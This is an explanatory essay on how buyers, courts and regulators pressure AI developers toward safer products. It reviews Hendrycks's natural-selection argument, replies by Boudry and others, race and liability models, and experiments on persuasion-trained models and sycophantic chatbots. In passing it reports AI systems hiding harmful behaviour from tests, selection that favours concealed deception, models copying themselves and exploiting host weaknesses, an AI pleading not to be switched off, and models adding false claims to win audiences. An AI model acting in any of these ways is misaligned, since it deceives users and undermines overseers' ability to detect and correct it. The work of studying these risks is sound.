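# Market, liability and regulatory pressures for safer AI behavior since 2023

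## The 2023 argument and the pressures set against it

If an AI system is unsafe, buyers may go elsewhere, a court may award damages, and a government may fine the maker or forbid the sale. Drug companies and airlines have faced such pressures for decades. These pressures became a practical concern for AI companies around 2023, when chatbots turned from research demonstrations into products that millions of people and businesses use.

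Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, released *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* in March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT. The paper makes an influential case for pessimism, arguing that competition works on AI systems as natural selection works on organisms, and that the systems that win will tend to have traits that harm people. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls it seminal, although he disputes its main inference. If competition does select for harmful traits, then anything that makes a less safe AI product lose sales, money or permission to operate selects against them. The strength of these counter-selection pressures is disputed.

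### Three conditions for selection

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which natural selection will occur in any population, with or without genes. Members must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). An AI system's fitness is how widely people use it or its design, copy it, or continue it in later systems.

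Hendrycks thinks AI development easily meets all three conditions. He expects many systems, because armies, companies and private users want different things and because a group of varied models tends to make better decisions than one model alone. He doubts that one laboratory will produce a single all-powerful machine overnight. Traits are retained because developers adapt the last version to make the next. Even a model trained from scratch inherits the architecture, datasets and training environments of its predecessors, and rivals imitate whatever sells. Fitness differs because accurate and cheap systems win more users than others.

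These are low bars. Languages, musical genres and car designs clear them too, as Hendrycks himself points out. The conditions establish that some traits will spread at the expense of others and leave open which traits those will be. A formula that the geneticist George Price published in 1970, and which Hendrycks cites in support of the conditions, helps to locate the gap. In its usual form it reads:

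Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Let z be the strength of some trait in each system, such as a readiness to cut corners, and let w be the system's fitness. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is positive when corner-cutting systems spread more than the rest. The second covers changes within a line of descent, as when a developer trains the habit out of the next version. The formula doesn't fix the sign of either term. A buyer who drops a reckless product lowers the first, and a developer who retrains a model for fear of a lawsuit lowers the second. So the argument needs a further premise about which traits raise fitness.

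### "Selfish" without intent

One premise of Hendrycks's argument is that selection tends to favor selfishness. He defines selfish behavior as behavior that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, regardless of the system's intentions, if it has any. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke bears the ant no malice, but the behavior spread because flukes that did this left more descendants.

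Cooperation also evolves, mostly among relatives or among animals that can return a favor. Hendrycks expects neither kind of cooperation to protect people, because humans are not related to AI systems and a system far more capable than any human would gain little from exchanging favors with people.

Hendrycks counts a wide range of AI behavior as selfish. His examples include an AI that pleads with its user not to switch it off, one that makes its users dependent, one that helps engineers build successors that people find harder to interpret, and one that automates a task and leaves someone jobless. No product-safety court would treat a lost job as a defect, and the buyer may have bought the system to replace that worker. Market and legal pressures could therefore completely prevent dangerous conduct without affecting much of what Hendrycks calls selfishness.

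### What Hendrycks said about the opposing forces

He grants that some economic incentives favor safer models but says they are "being outweighed by the desire for performance". As evidence, he cites the history of AI design, in which he argues that developers traded transparency and control for performance at each step. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that an engineer could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess two decades later by playing against itself, was stronger and far harder to understand. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots, developers discovered some abilities only after release. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, users had got past its refusals and obtained instructions for building a bomb.

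That history is evidence of what developers valued, but it is weak evidence of how strong safety incentives are. For most of it, hardly anyone was paying, suing or fining an AI developer over whether its systems were opaque or readable. An opaque system also doesn't necessarily do more harm in use than a readable one. In March 2023 there was little other evidence, and the sentence is best read as an early judgment.

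In the paper's hypothetical story of the future, companies give their AI agents rules of varying strictness. One agent must never break the law, while another may break it when it expects to escape notice or when the fines do not exceed the profits. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so over time it earns more and its design spreads. It weighs the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and having to pay, multiplied by the amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that a violation brings in $1 million, the fine is $5 million and the chance of having to pay it is one in ten. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the violation is profitable. If the chance rises to one in three, it no longer is. Fines could therefore deter violations, but Hendrycks doubts that they will be large enough, or certain enough, to matter.

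Hendrycks sees the most trouble with detection. To pass US emissions tests, Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during a test, and its cars polluted more on the road. He also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations and have mostly taught aggressive people to hide it. An AI agent that can tell a test from real use might also learn to hide harmful behavior, and punishment would then select for agents that conceal it.

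Yet some cases in the paper point the other way. Internet Explorer lost its users despite Microsoft's monopoly, partly because it had a reputation for poor security. Hendrycks lists regulation among the things that affect the fitness of a car design. He recommends regulating AI as the United States regulates aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft before it enters service and revises its rules after accidents. He cites a 95% fall in US commercial aviation deaths over twenty years. His one reservation is that aviation rules are "written in blood", and he wants AI rules to come before the disasters. But he counts regulation as one imperfect layer among several, and he ends by urging companies and nations to cooperate so closely that the competitive pressure disappears.

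Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) said more about law in a companion paper three months later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They recommended that developers of general-purpose AI bear legal liability for what their systems do. Under strict liability, where the maker pays for harm whether or not it was careless, they expect companies to cut risks and buy insurance, which would bring the price of an AI service closer to its full cost to society. They also argue that a company will develop a safeguard if it cannot sell without one. Yet they say humans have only "nominal influence" over which AI systems competition selects. These positions are compatible because the recommendations concern what law could do, while the pessimism concerns what companies were doing under the law of 2023. Their critics Boudry and Friederich also give law a role, replying in *The Selfish Machine?*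 that competition need not erode safety where buyers, regulators and courts reward it, which leaves the empirical question of how much they do.

### Four pressures and how each could change a product

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had already traced the incentives for safe products to market forces, liability law and regulation. Market forces divide usefully into two kinds, because a company can lose business from its own customers or lose standing with people who never bought anything.

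Customers who can tell which AI systems are safer will choose those, or pay less for riskier ones. This gives sellers a commercial reason to retrain their models or limit what the models are allowed to do.

A public failure can damage a company's reputation and drive away future customers as well as current ones. A company that fears this will test more before release and may hold a product back.

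Liability gives the maker of an AI system a reason to add safeguards, because a court can make the maker compensate people the system harms. An insurer that covers the maker therefore also has a reason to ask for safeguards.

**Regulation.** A government can require testing or particular safeguards before a product is sold, and can fine those who don't comply. Regulation is the only one of the four pressures that can be applied to a product before anyone has been harmed.

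All of these pressures depend on information, which Askell and colleagues thought was lacking for AI. Buyers cannot judge a neural network's safety by looking at it, and its developers and regulators may misjudge it too. The people harmed are often not the customers. For example, a biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment hurts the accused, who did not buy it. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any company could pay. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof, and liability deters such a company less than it should. Regulation is also difficult because rules arrive slowly and AI companies can move to another country.

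The effect of these pressures depends largely on whether harm is visible, meaning that a buyer, victim, court or regulator can notice it and trace it to a product. Hidden harm goes unnoticed, appears late or falls on people with no claim against the maker. Buyers, the public and courts can respond only to visible harm. Regulators could address some hidden harm by requiring tests, if they know what to test for.

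Competition weakens whatever incentive for safety remains. A company that cuts safety work to move faster improves its own expected position and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut too. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that established industries already bear more of the cost of their failures. On that view, the four pressures keep companies from cutting safety below some minimum, and no such minimum had been established for AI in 2019.

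### Four things called "safety"

People use "safer" to refer to at least four properties of an AI system, and a pressure can affect one without affecting the others.

Reliability at a task is the easiest kind of safety to sell, because a business whose AI agent deletes the wrong files quickly notices and bears the loss itself. Buyers will probably push hard for reliability, but this is difficult to distinguish from demand for performance, since an agent that doesn't delete the wrong files is also a better agent.

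Users may like what harms them, so satisfying them does not always protect them. Hendrycks described how training can teach a model sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. People reward answers they believe to be true, so the model can learn to give answers that fit their beliefs. Pressure to satisfy customers can make this worse. A lawsuit by an injured user addresses the harm more directly, provided that the user or the family can show what caused the injury.

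When a product is misused, the customer does the harm and the victim has no part in the sale. Askell and colleagues used the example of facial recognition, for which Microsoft had requested regulation. They observed that safeguards against misuse may not be worth their cost to a company that faces neither liability nor rules.

A system stays under human control when it keeps within its permissions and accepts correction and shutdown. The market may favor systems that are harder to control. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so deeply built into daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. The second survives, and its owner may regard the deep integration as good service. A failure of control can also stay hidden until it is serious.

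Progress on one property can even raise the danger from another. Fine-tuning models to please users reduces toxic language, a common measure of safety. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it also makes the models more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if it is misused or out of control. They conclude that a safety measure should improve relative to general capability before anyone credits it with lowering overall risk. Similarly, a company can publish better policies without making its systems behave more safely, that is, without reducing the harmful or unauthorized actions they take in use.

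### Four questions to ask of each pressure

One test of a pressure is whether it cost the company money. A fine, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium is firmer evidence than a threat that nobody carries out, although such a threat may still frighten a company. Timing also matters. Ford rushed the Pinto through development in 25 months, with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision, and a jury eventually held the company liable. Hendrycks and colleagues use the case to show that the verdict came too late for the people who died. It could still have come in time to make the next car safer.

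Evidence that a pressure changed an AI system's behavior has to come from what the system does in ordinary use, or from tests that it cannot recognize as tests. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected the tests, so a regulator who counted passes would have recorded a success.

It is hard to show that the pressure caused the change, even in the cases that seem clearest. Internet Explorer had a reputation for being insecure, but also for being slow and failing to display many websites, so we cannot tell from its decline how many users left over security. Hendrycks takes the fall in aviation deaths from the FAA itself, and the figure does not separate the effect of regulation from that of better engineering or airlines' own fear of a crash. In AI, the rival explanation is usually that newer models are more capable and make fewer mistakes anyway.

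Whether the change lasted when rivals moved faster bears most directly on Hendrycks's judgment, because he never denied that companies would sometimes choose safety when it required little sacrifice. Hendrycks and colleagues point to two companies that began with good intentions. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work free of any need for financial return, but in 2019 it adopted a capped-profit structure to raise money against richer competitors. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later spoke of the "necessity of commercialization". Neither company had a customer, court or regulator holding it to its first plan. A counter-selection pressure has to keep a safeguard in place after a competitor has shipped without one, which those intentions could not do.

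## When theory says buyers, courts and regulators can outweigh a race

A safeguard can withstand competition from faster rivals only if the people who decide which AI systems spread keep rewarding it. Since 2023, philosophers and biologists have argued about who those people are and whether they can tell what they are choosing. Game theorists and economists have calculated how large a penalty must be to cancel the advantage of rushing.

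### Breeding and blind selection

Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They differ from one another, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more descendants than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating.

Boudry and Friederich build their reply to Hendrycks on this example. They argue that selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody chooses which ones reproduce. When a breeder chooses, the result depends on what the breeder wants. A population is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes their control. On this definition, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decided which ones to build, approve and release. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of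 itself.

This reply uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian population, variants arise by accident, offspring inherit only from their parents, and change comes in small steps. AI developers, by contrast, make deliberate changes, borrow from competitors and sometimes replace an entire design. Boudry and Friederich think that the more foresight goes into selecting AI systems, the less we should expect them to have the traits of wild animals.

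They say explicitly that domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could likewise select AI systems for lethality. The argument shows only that competition alone need not make AI systems selfish. It gives no reason to expect safe products unless someone with power over which products survive wants them to be safe.

In an appendix to his 2023 paper, Hendrycks anticipates this objection and explains why he does not separate artificial from natural selection. People nominally in charge often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so competition effectively determines the choice. If one developer removes a selfish trait and this makes the system less fit, another will build the fitter version. Once customers depend on a system, it may also be too late to select against its faults, much as nobody can now shut down the internet and design a more secure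 one. He adds that anyone who calls natural selection negligible has to argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones, and that they will face little competition.

The two sides are closer than they sound, because both accept that systems acquire the traits their selectors reward. They disagree about who sets the reward. Boudry and Friederich would call a company that releases whatever sells a breeder, and Hendrycks would call it an instrument of natural selection, but we can't tell from either label whether the safer product sells.

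### Why flying became safer

Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard. Boudry and Friederich credit better physics and engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers, who they think have cared most about safety. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident thoroughly, because a company that cuts corners can lose its reputation in a day. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy.

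Boudry and Friederich's other example is nuclear power. It became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste, although early critics predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Buyers can hardly have caused this, since households cannot choose electricity from the safer reactor. Regulators and engineers presumably deserve most of the credit. The example suggests that regulation can outweigh commercial pressure to rush, though Boudry and Friederich also cite analysts who think the rules became excessive and held the industry back.

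Boudry and Friederich use these cases to support their claim that competition need not erode safety where buyers, regulators and courts reward it. Aviation meets that condition unusually well. A crash is public, investigators can usually establish its cause, and the dead include the airline's own customers, so almost all the harm is visible rather than hidden. Boudry and Friederich may overstate buyers' role, since passengers probably compare fares more often than accident rates, but an airline can still expect to suffer for a crash.

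They name two ways in which AI differs. One is its breadth. A reactor can fail in specific, well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, and engineers have standard techniques for tracing each failure to its causes. AI could help someone make a bioweapon, concentrate political power or seize computing resources, and it carries risks that nobody has listed yet, so regulators would struggle to identify them all in advance. Boudry and Friederich answer that a wide range of uses will also bring a wide range of tests and rules, each selecting for something people want.

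The other difference is opacity. Engineers understand why an aircraft stays in the air far better than they understand why a large neural network gives a particular answer. The philosophers reply that opacity used to be normal. Breeders worked for millennia without knowing how inheritance works, and they still produced useful crops and animals, although now and then a dormant gene came back and made a crop poisonous. The philosophers say this often happened with potatoes.

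This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, because a potato can be poisonous without having any drive to dominate. It is less reassuring to customers, because breeders who had full control and wanted edible potatoes still sometimes got poisonous ones. Breeders who control reproduction may not be able to detect the fault before someone eats the potato.

### Many selectors, some of them fooled

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the dispute in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They trust breeding less than Boudry and Friederich do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarizes one reason in *AI species evolving like organisms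 may soon emerge*. Farmers selected for traits that left their control over the animals intact, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which makes a system better able to deceive people and escape their control.

Another objection is that AI companies are not the only ones selecting. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three write that even if an AI company selects for docility, later platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters, attackers may select for offensive power, and "markets can select for time-to-market over safety". Hobbyists and competitors also affect which versions spread, because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters.

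Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of farmers produced the medieval crop varieties without a central plan. He thinks varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one dangerous type. He compares a model tuned to be addictive with a cigarette that a tobacco company designed that way. In both cases, he argues, the harm comes from people pursuing a profit, not from blind evolution.

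This preserves the distinction but makes it much less reassuring in practice, because products that people design deliberately, such as cigarettes, can still do harm. Whether selection is blind matters a great deal in judging whether AI systems will seize power. But the list of later selectors still applies when judging whether AI products do less harm in use, and each of them will reward something other than safety until a customer, court or regulator makes that expensive.

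Boudry answers the worry about cognitive ability with the example of chess programs, which now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. But an AI agent that runs code on a network has more ways to escape control than a chess program, which can only choose moves. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which current systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which systems made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They do not claim that evolution produced this behavior, but they say it makes a shift from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario possible.

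Their exchange about deception bears most directly on penalties, which work only on behavior that someone notices. Müller and colleagues expect people to judge complex AI systems by outward behavior alone, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find by testing. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry mostly grants this and points out that dog breeders also judged by outward behavior alone. But he denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more descendants because the patterns fool predators, whereas he says a deployed model's future does not depend on how well it fools anyone.

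That is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier claim that AI laboratories invariably respond to deceptive behavior by retraining the model and selecting against the behavior in later releases. If they do, they select only against the deception they detect. This kind of selection favors concealment, as Hendrycks had warned, and requires no motive on the model's part. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich called the argument from deception close to circular, since an AI would already have to be selfish to have any reason to hide its selfishness. That objection has force against the idea of a scheming machine, but it doesn't apply to this kind of selection. They also want a reason to think that deceptiveness could build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively. That demand is harder to meet, and nobody in the debate has measured whether such a buildup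 occurs.

The two sides disagree mostly about how strong policy should be. Both would ban the release of self-replicating agents. The abstract of the April paper, reprinted by The Living Library, also calls for controls on replication and for reshaping selection pressures "so that deception and loss of control are disfavored". Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, by which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution has itself caused harm. He blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power, and for governments' suspension of the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine over blood clots that the disease itself caused far more often. Counter-selection pressure can be too strong as well as too weak, and arguments about breeding cannot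 establish the right strength.

### A race in which safety costs speed

A mathematical model can at least help identify what the right strength of these pressures depends on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

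A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

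s = μ / (e × n)

whenever μ is smaller than e × n. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

With five teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is one fifth and the probability of disaster is 80%. With two teams, the probability is 50%, and it falls to zero if they also halve their enmity. A larger μ also reduces the risk, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when skill matters more than haste.

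Information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the model's formulas give no risk if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A leader who can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. A disclosure rule could give buyers the information they need about product safety without revealing to developers how capable their rivals are.

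Armstrong and colleagues left out courts and fines, but their method extends to them easily. Let a team that causes a disaster also pay a penalty L, measured in the same units as the prize. The same balance of gain and loss then gives

s = (L + (1 + L) × μ/n) / (e + L)

For five teams with full enmity and μ = 1, a penalty as large as the prize cuts the probability of disaster from 80% to 30%. If the authorities can collect only a third of that penalty, the probability falls only to 55%. So within the model, a penalty can greatly reduce the risk of disaster even in a fierce race, as long as someone can make the winning team pay for a disaster it causes.

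The model's weakest assumption is that the race has one winner and ends at one moment. AI companies sell competing products and release new versions several times a year. When smaller failures come to light, buyers and courts can respond before the next release. The model fits a final race to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI better than it fits the chatbot market.

### Copying the strategy that pays

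Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies become common when players choose repeatedly and copy the strategies that earn more. The computer scientist The Anh Han has used it to model AI races. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts found that the outcome depends heavily on how long it takes to win. If one developer can gain a decisive lead quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms everyone else. But private and public interests conflict in this way only for some combinations of risk and timing. In other cases, a rule that forces everyone to slow down can leave society worse off.

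Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, combined a model of this kind with a test on people. Two players raced for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Choosing Unsafe also raised that player's own risk. Someone who always chose it faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and someone who chose it half the time faced half that. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has frontier language models play the game and allows more than two companies, states that a player who loses the final draw forfeits everything earned in the race, including the prize.

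This private risk works like an expected penalty, and in the evolutionary model, raising it makes players more cautious, as a regulator would hope. The model has four strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, and two that respond to the opponent's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With strong selection, Always Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10%. The responsive strategy that opens with Unsafe does best at 60%, and the one that opens with Safe does best only at 90%. So a moderate penalty is enough to make players responsive, but they open with Safe only when it is severe.

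Before collecting data from the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The opponent's last choice did. In the fullest analysis, which covers 338 participants, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, other things equal.

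The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after both sides had played Safe, but the result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. The researchers ran these exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed.

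They conclude that policy should try to reduce competitive pressure instead of relying only on individual risk. Their experiment can't show that reducing competitive pressure would help, because every pair of players faced the same competition and only the risk varied. The null result is more informative, since it suggests that raising an already heavy penalty may do little while a rival is visibly cutting corners.

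The evolutionary model's doubtful assumption is that players faithfully copy the more successful strategies. To fit the experimental data best, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make selection two hundred times weaker than in their standard case and let players switch strategies at random more often. Companies have accountants, so they may follow profits more closely than volunteers in an experiment do. If they don't, even a well-chosen penalty will change the market slowly.

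### What a court can collect

In the experiment, a bad draw always brought a penalty, and the player could always pay it. Neither is guaranteed in a lawsuit. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyzes what happens when a defendant can't pay in full. A company can lose no more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount has no further effect on its decisions.

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $5 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $10 million of expected harm, twice its price. Under strict liability, a company that can pay the full $1 billion will buy it. But a company worth $200 million will not, because the safeguard would reduce its expected payment by only $2 million, from 2% to 1% of $200 million. The safeguard pays for itself only if the company is worth at least $500 million.

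Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, so buying the safeguard removes the whole 2% risk of paying. A company worth $250 million would then find the safeguard worthwhile. Strict liability, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for general-purpose AI, therefore fails to motivate some poorer companies that negligence would. But under negligence, a court must decide what reasonable care means for a technology whose developers may themselves disagree about it.

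A company that cannot pay for a disaster has less reason to insure against one, because part of the premium would go toward losses that otherwise fall on the victims. A law could require companies to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital. If insurance is required, its deterrent effect depends on how well the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares courts with regulators. Liability works better when companies know more about their own risks than a government agency does. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue because the damage is spread thinly or its source is hard to prove. AI seems to combine the conditions that favor each. Developers know their models better than any agency, yet the worst harms could exceed any company's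 assets and many lesser ones would be hard to trace. Shavell concludes that liability and regulation work best together, which fits this mix of conditions.

The theory's doubtful assumption is that companies weigh only expected costs. Managers may dread a public trial more than the damages, and they may dismiss a 2% risk altogether.

### An illustrative market for careful and hasty products

The strength of the penalty, its timing and the visibility of the harm interact, and a small calculation shows how. All the figures are illustrative. Two AI products, one careful and one hasty, start with half the market each. In every release cycle the hasty product grows 10% more than the careful one, because its maker skips some of the testing. After N cycles the careful product's share is

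careful share = 1 / (1 + [g × (1 − v × p)]^N)

Here g is the hasty product's growth factor relative to the careful one, in this case 1.1. The expected penalty per cycle, p, is expressed as a fraction of g and can represent lost customers, damages, fines or delayed approvals. v is the fraction of that penalty the hasty company bears, which falls below 1 when some of the harm stays hidden.

| Case | Hasty product's relative growth per cycle | Careful share after ten cycles |
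|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.10 | 28% |
| Penalty of 15%, fully felt | 0.935 | 66% |
| Penalty of 15%, one third felt | 1.045 | 39% |
| Penalty of 15%, starting only after the fifth cycle | 1.10, then 0.935 | 46% |
| Penalty of 15%, but a speed advantage of 20% | 1.02 | 45% |

The careful product keeps a constant share when the felt penalty, v × p, equals 1 − 1/g, which is about 9% for a 10% advantage. Below this threshold the careful product's share shrinks toward zero, however slowly, and above it the hasty product's share does. A 15% penalty is well above the threshold if the company feels all of it, but if hidden harm removes more than about two fifths of the penalty, the hasty product wins.

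Larger speed advantages take much heavier penalties to offset. An advantage of 20% requires a penalty of about 17%, and an advantage of 50%, the ratio of steps in the race experiment, requires 33%. The same penalty is also much less effective if it comes late. When it starts only after the fifth cycle, the careful product ends with 46% of the market instead of 66%, because the hasty product has had five cycles to spread.

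Larger awards cannot always make up for weak detection. If authorities catch one hasty product in twenty per cycle, and each hasty company owns nothing but its product, the average penalty cannot exceed 5% of the product's value, which is below the break-even point. Doubling the damages would change nothing, because the companies caught would have nothing left to pay with. Only catching more companies, or reaching the assets of a richer parent or an insurer, would help.

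The least realistic assumption is that a penalty slows a company's growth. A company with patient investors can pay a fine with their money and keep adding users at the same rate. A licensing rule avoids this problem because a product that cannot legally be sold does not grow. The formula also leaves out the better outcome, in which the hasty company responds to its first lawsuit by retraining its model. That change belongs to the second term of Price's equation, and market shares affect only the first, so safer behavior could spread through a whole industry without any company losing market share.

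Calculations like these can identify the conditions that decide the result, such as the size of the speed advantage or the fraction of harm that comes to light, but not their actual values. Nobody has measured μ for AI development, and the 10% and 15% above are round numbers chosen to show both outcomes. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) raise the same difficulty about the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, which they think regulators will struggle to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The threshold that penalties from buyers, courts and regulators must exceed is easy to write down, but whether real penalties exceed it depends on what companies have actually lost and how much speed they gained by taking the risk.

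## Experiments on models and users under competitive pressure

Experiments let researchers set what a market rewards and observe how models or people respond. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used this approach to test whether language models become less truthful as they get better at winning over an audience.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each chose the version they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to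 stay truthful throughout.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 products, candidates or articles not used in training. GPT-4o compared each message with the original product description, biography or article and flagged false claims. The results below are for text feedback, which usually won more of the audience.

| Setting and model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Messages with false claims, before and after |
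|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The campaign statements also used more populist rhetoric, and the posts encouraged harmful behavior more often.

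The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper than the table does. It gives relative increases, so Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% appears as a 188.6% rise in disinformation. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

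Lying also explains little of the gain in sales. Llama's additional false pitches made up about 0.3% of all its pitches. Even if each had won a sale that would otherwise have been lost, they would account for only a twentieth of the 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. A seller who screened out the false pitches would therefore have kept nearly all the extra sales, and a small penalty should be enough to make screening worthwhile. Qwen's social media posts are more concerning, because by the same calculation false claims could account for up to two fifths of the gain.

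It is also unclear how much of the change came from competition. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches, so some of the damage could come from the extra training itself. This is plausible because Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful while winning almost no additional customers. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

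Training did make at least Llama's sales pitches more persuasive to people. Human participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. But they saw only the pitches, so they had no way to notice a false one. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications.

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's system rejected the election material. They found no comparable barrier for the sales or social media material.

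### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Sycophancy is a good test of consumer choice because it may harm the same user it flatters. Users who recognized the harm would presumably switch to another product.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version that took their side or one that didn't. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in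 the right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends.

These numbers come from comparing a flattering chatbot with one that few companies would sell. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, the team reported that it had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. Their results show that people prefer a chatbot that flatters them to one that condemns them, but not whether they prefer it to a fair-minded one.

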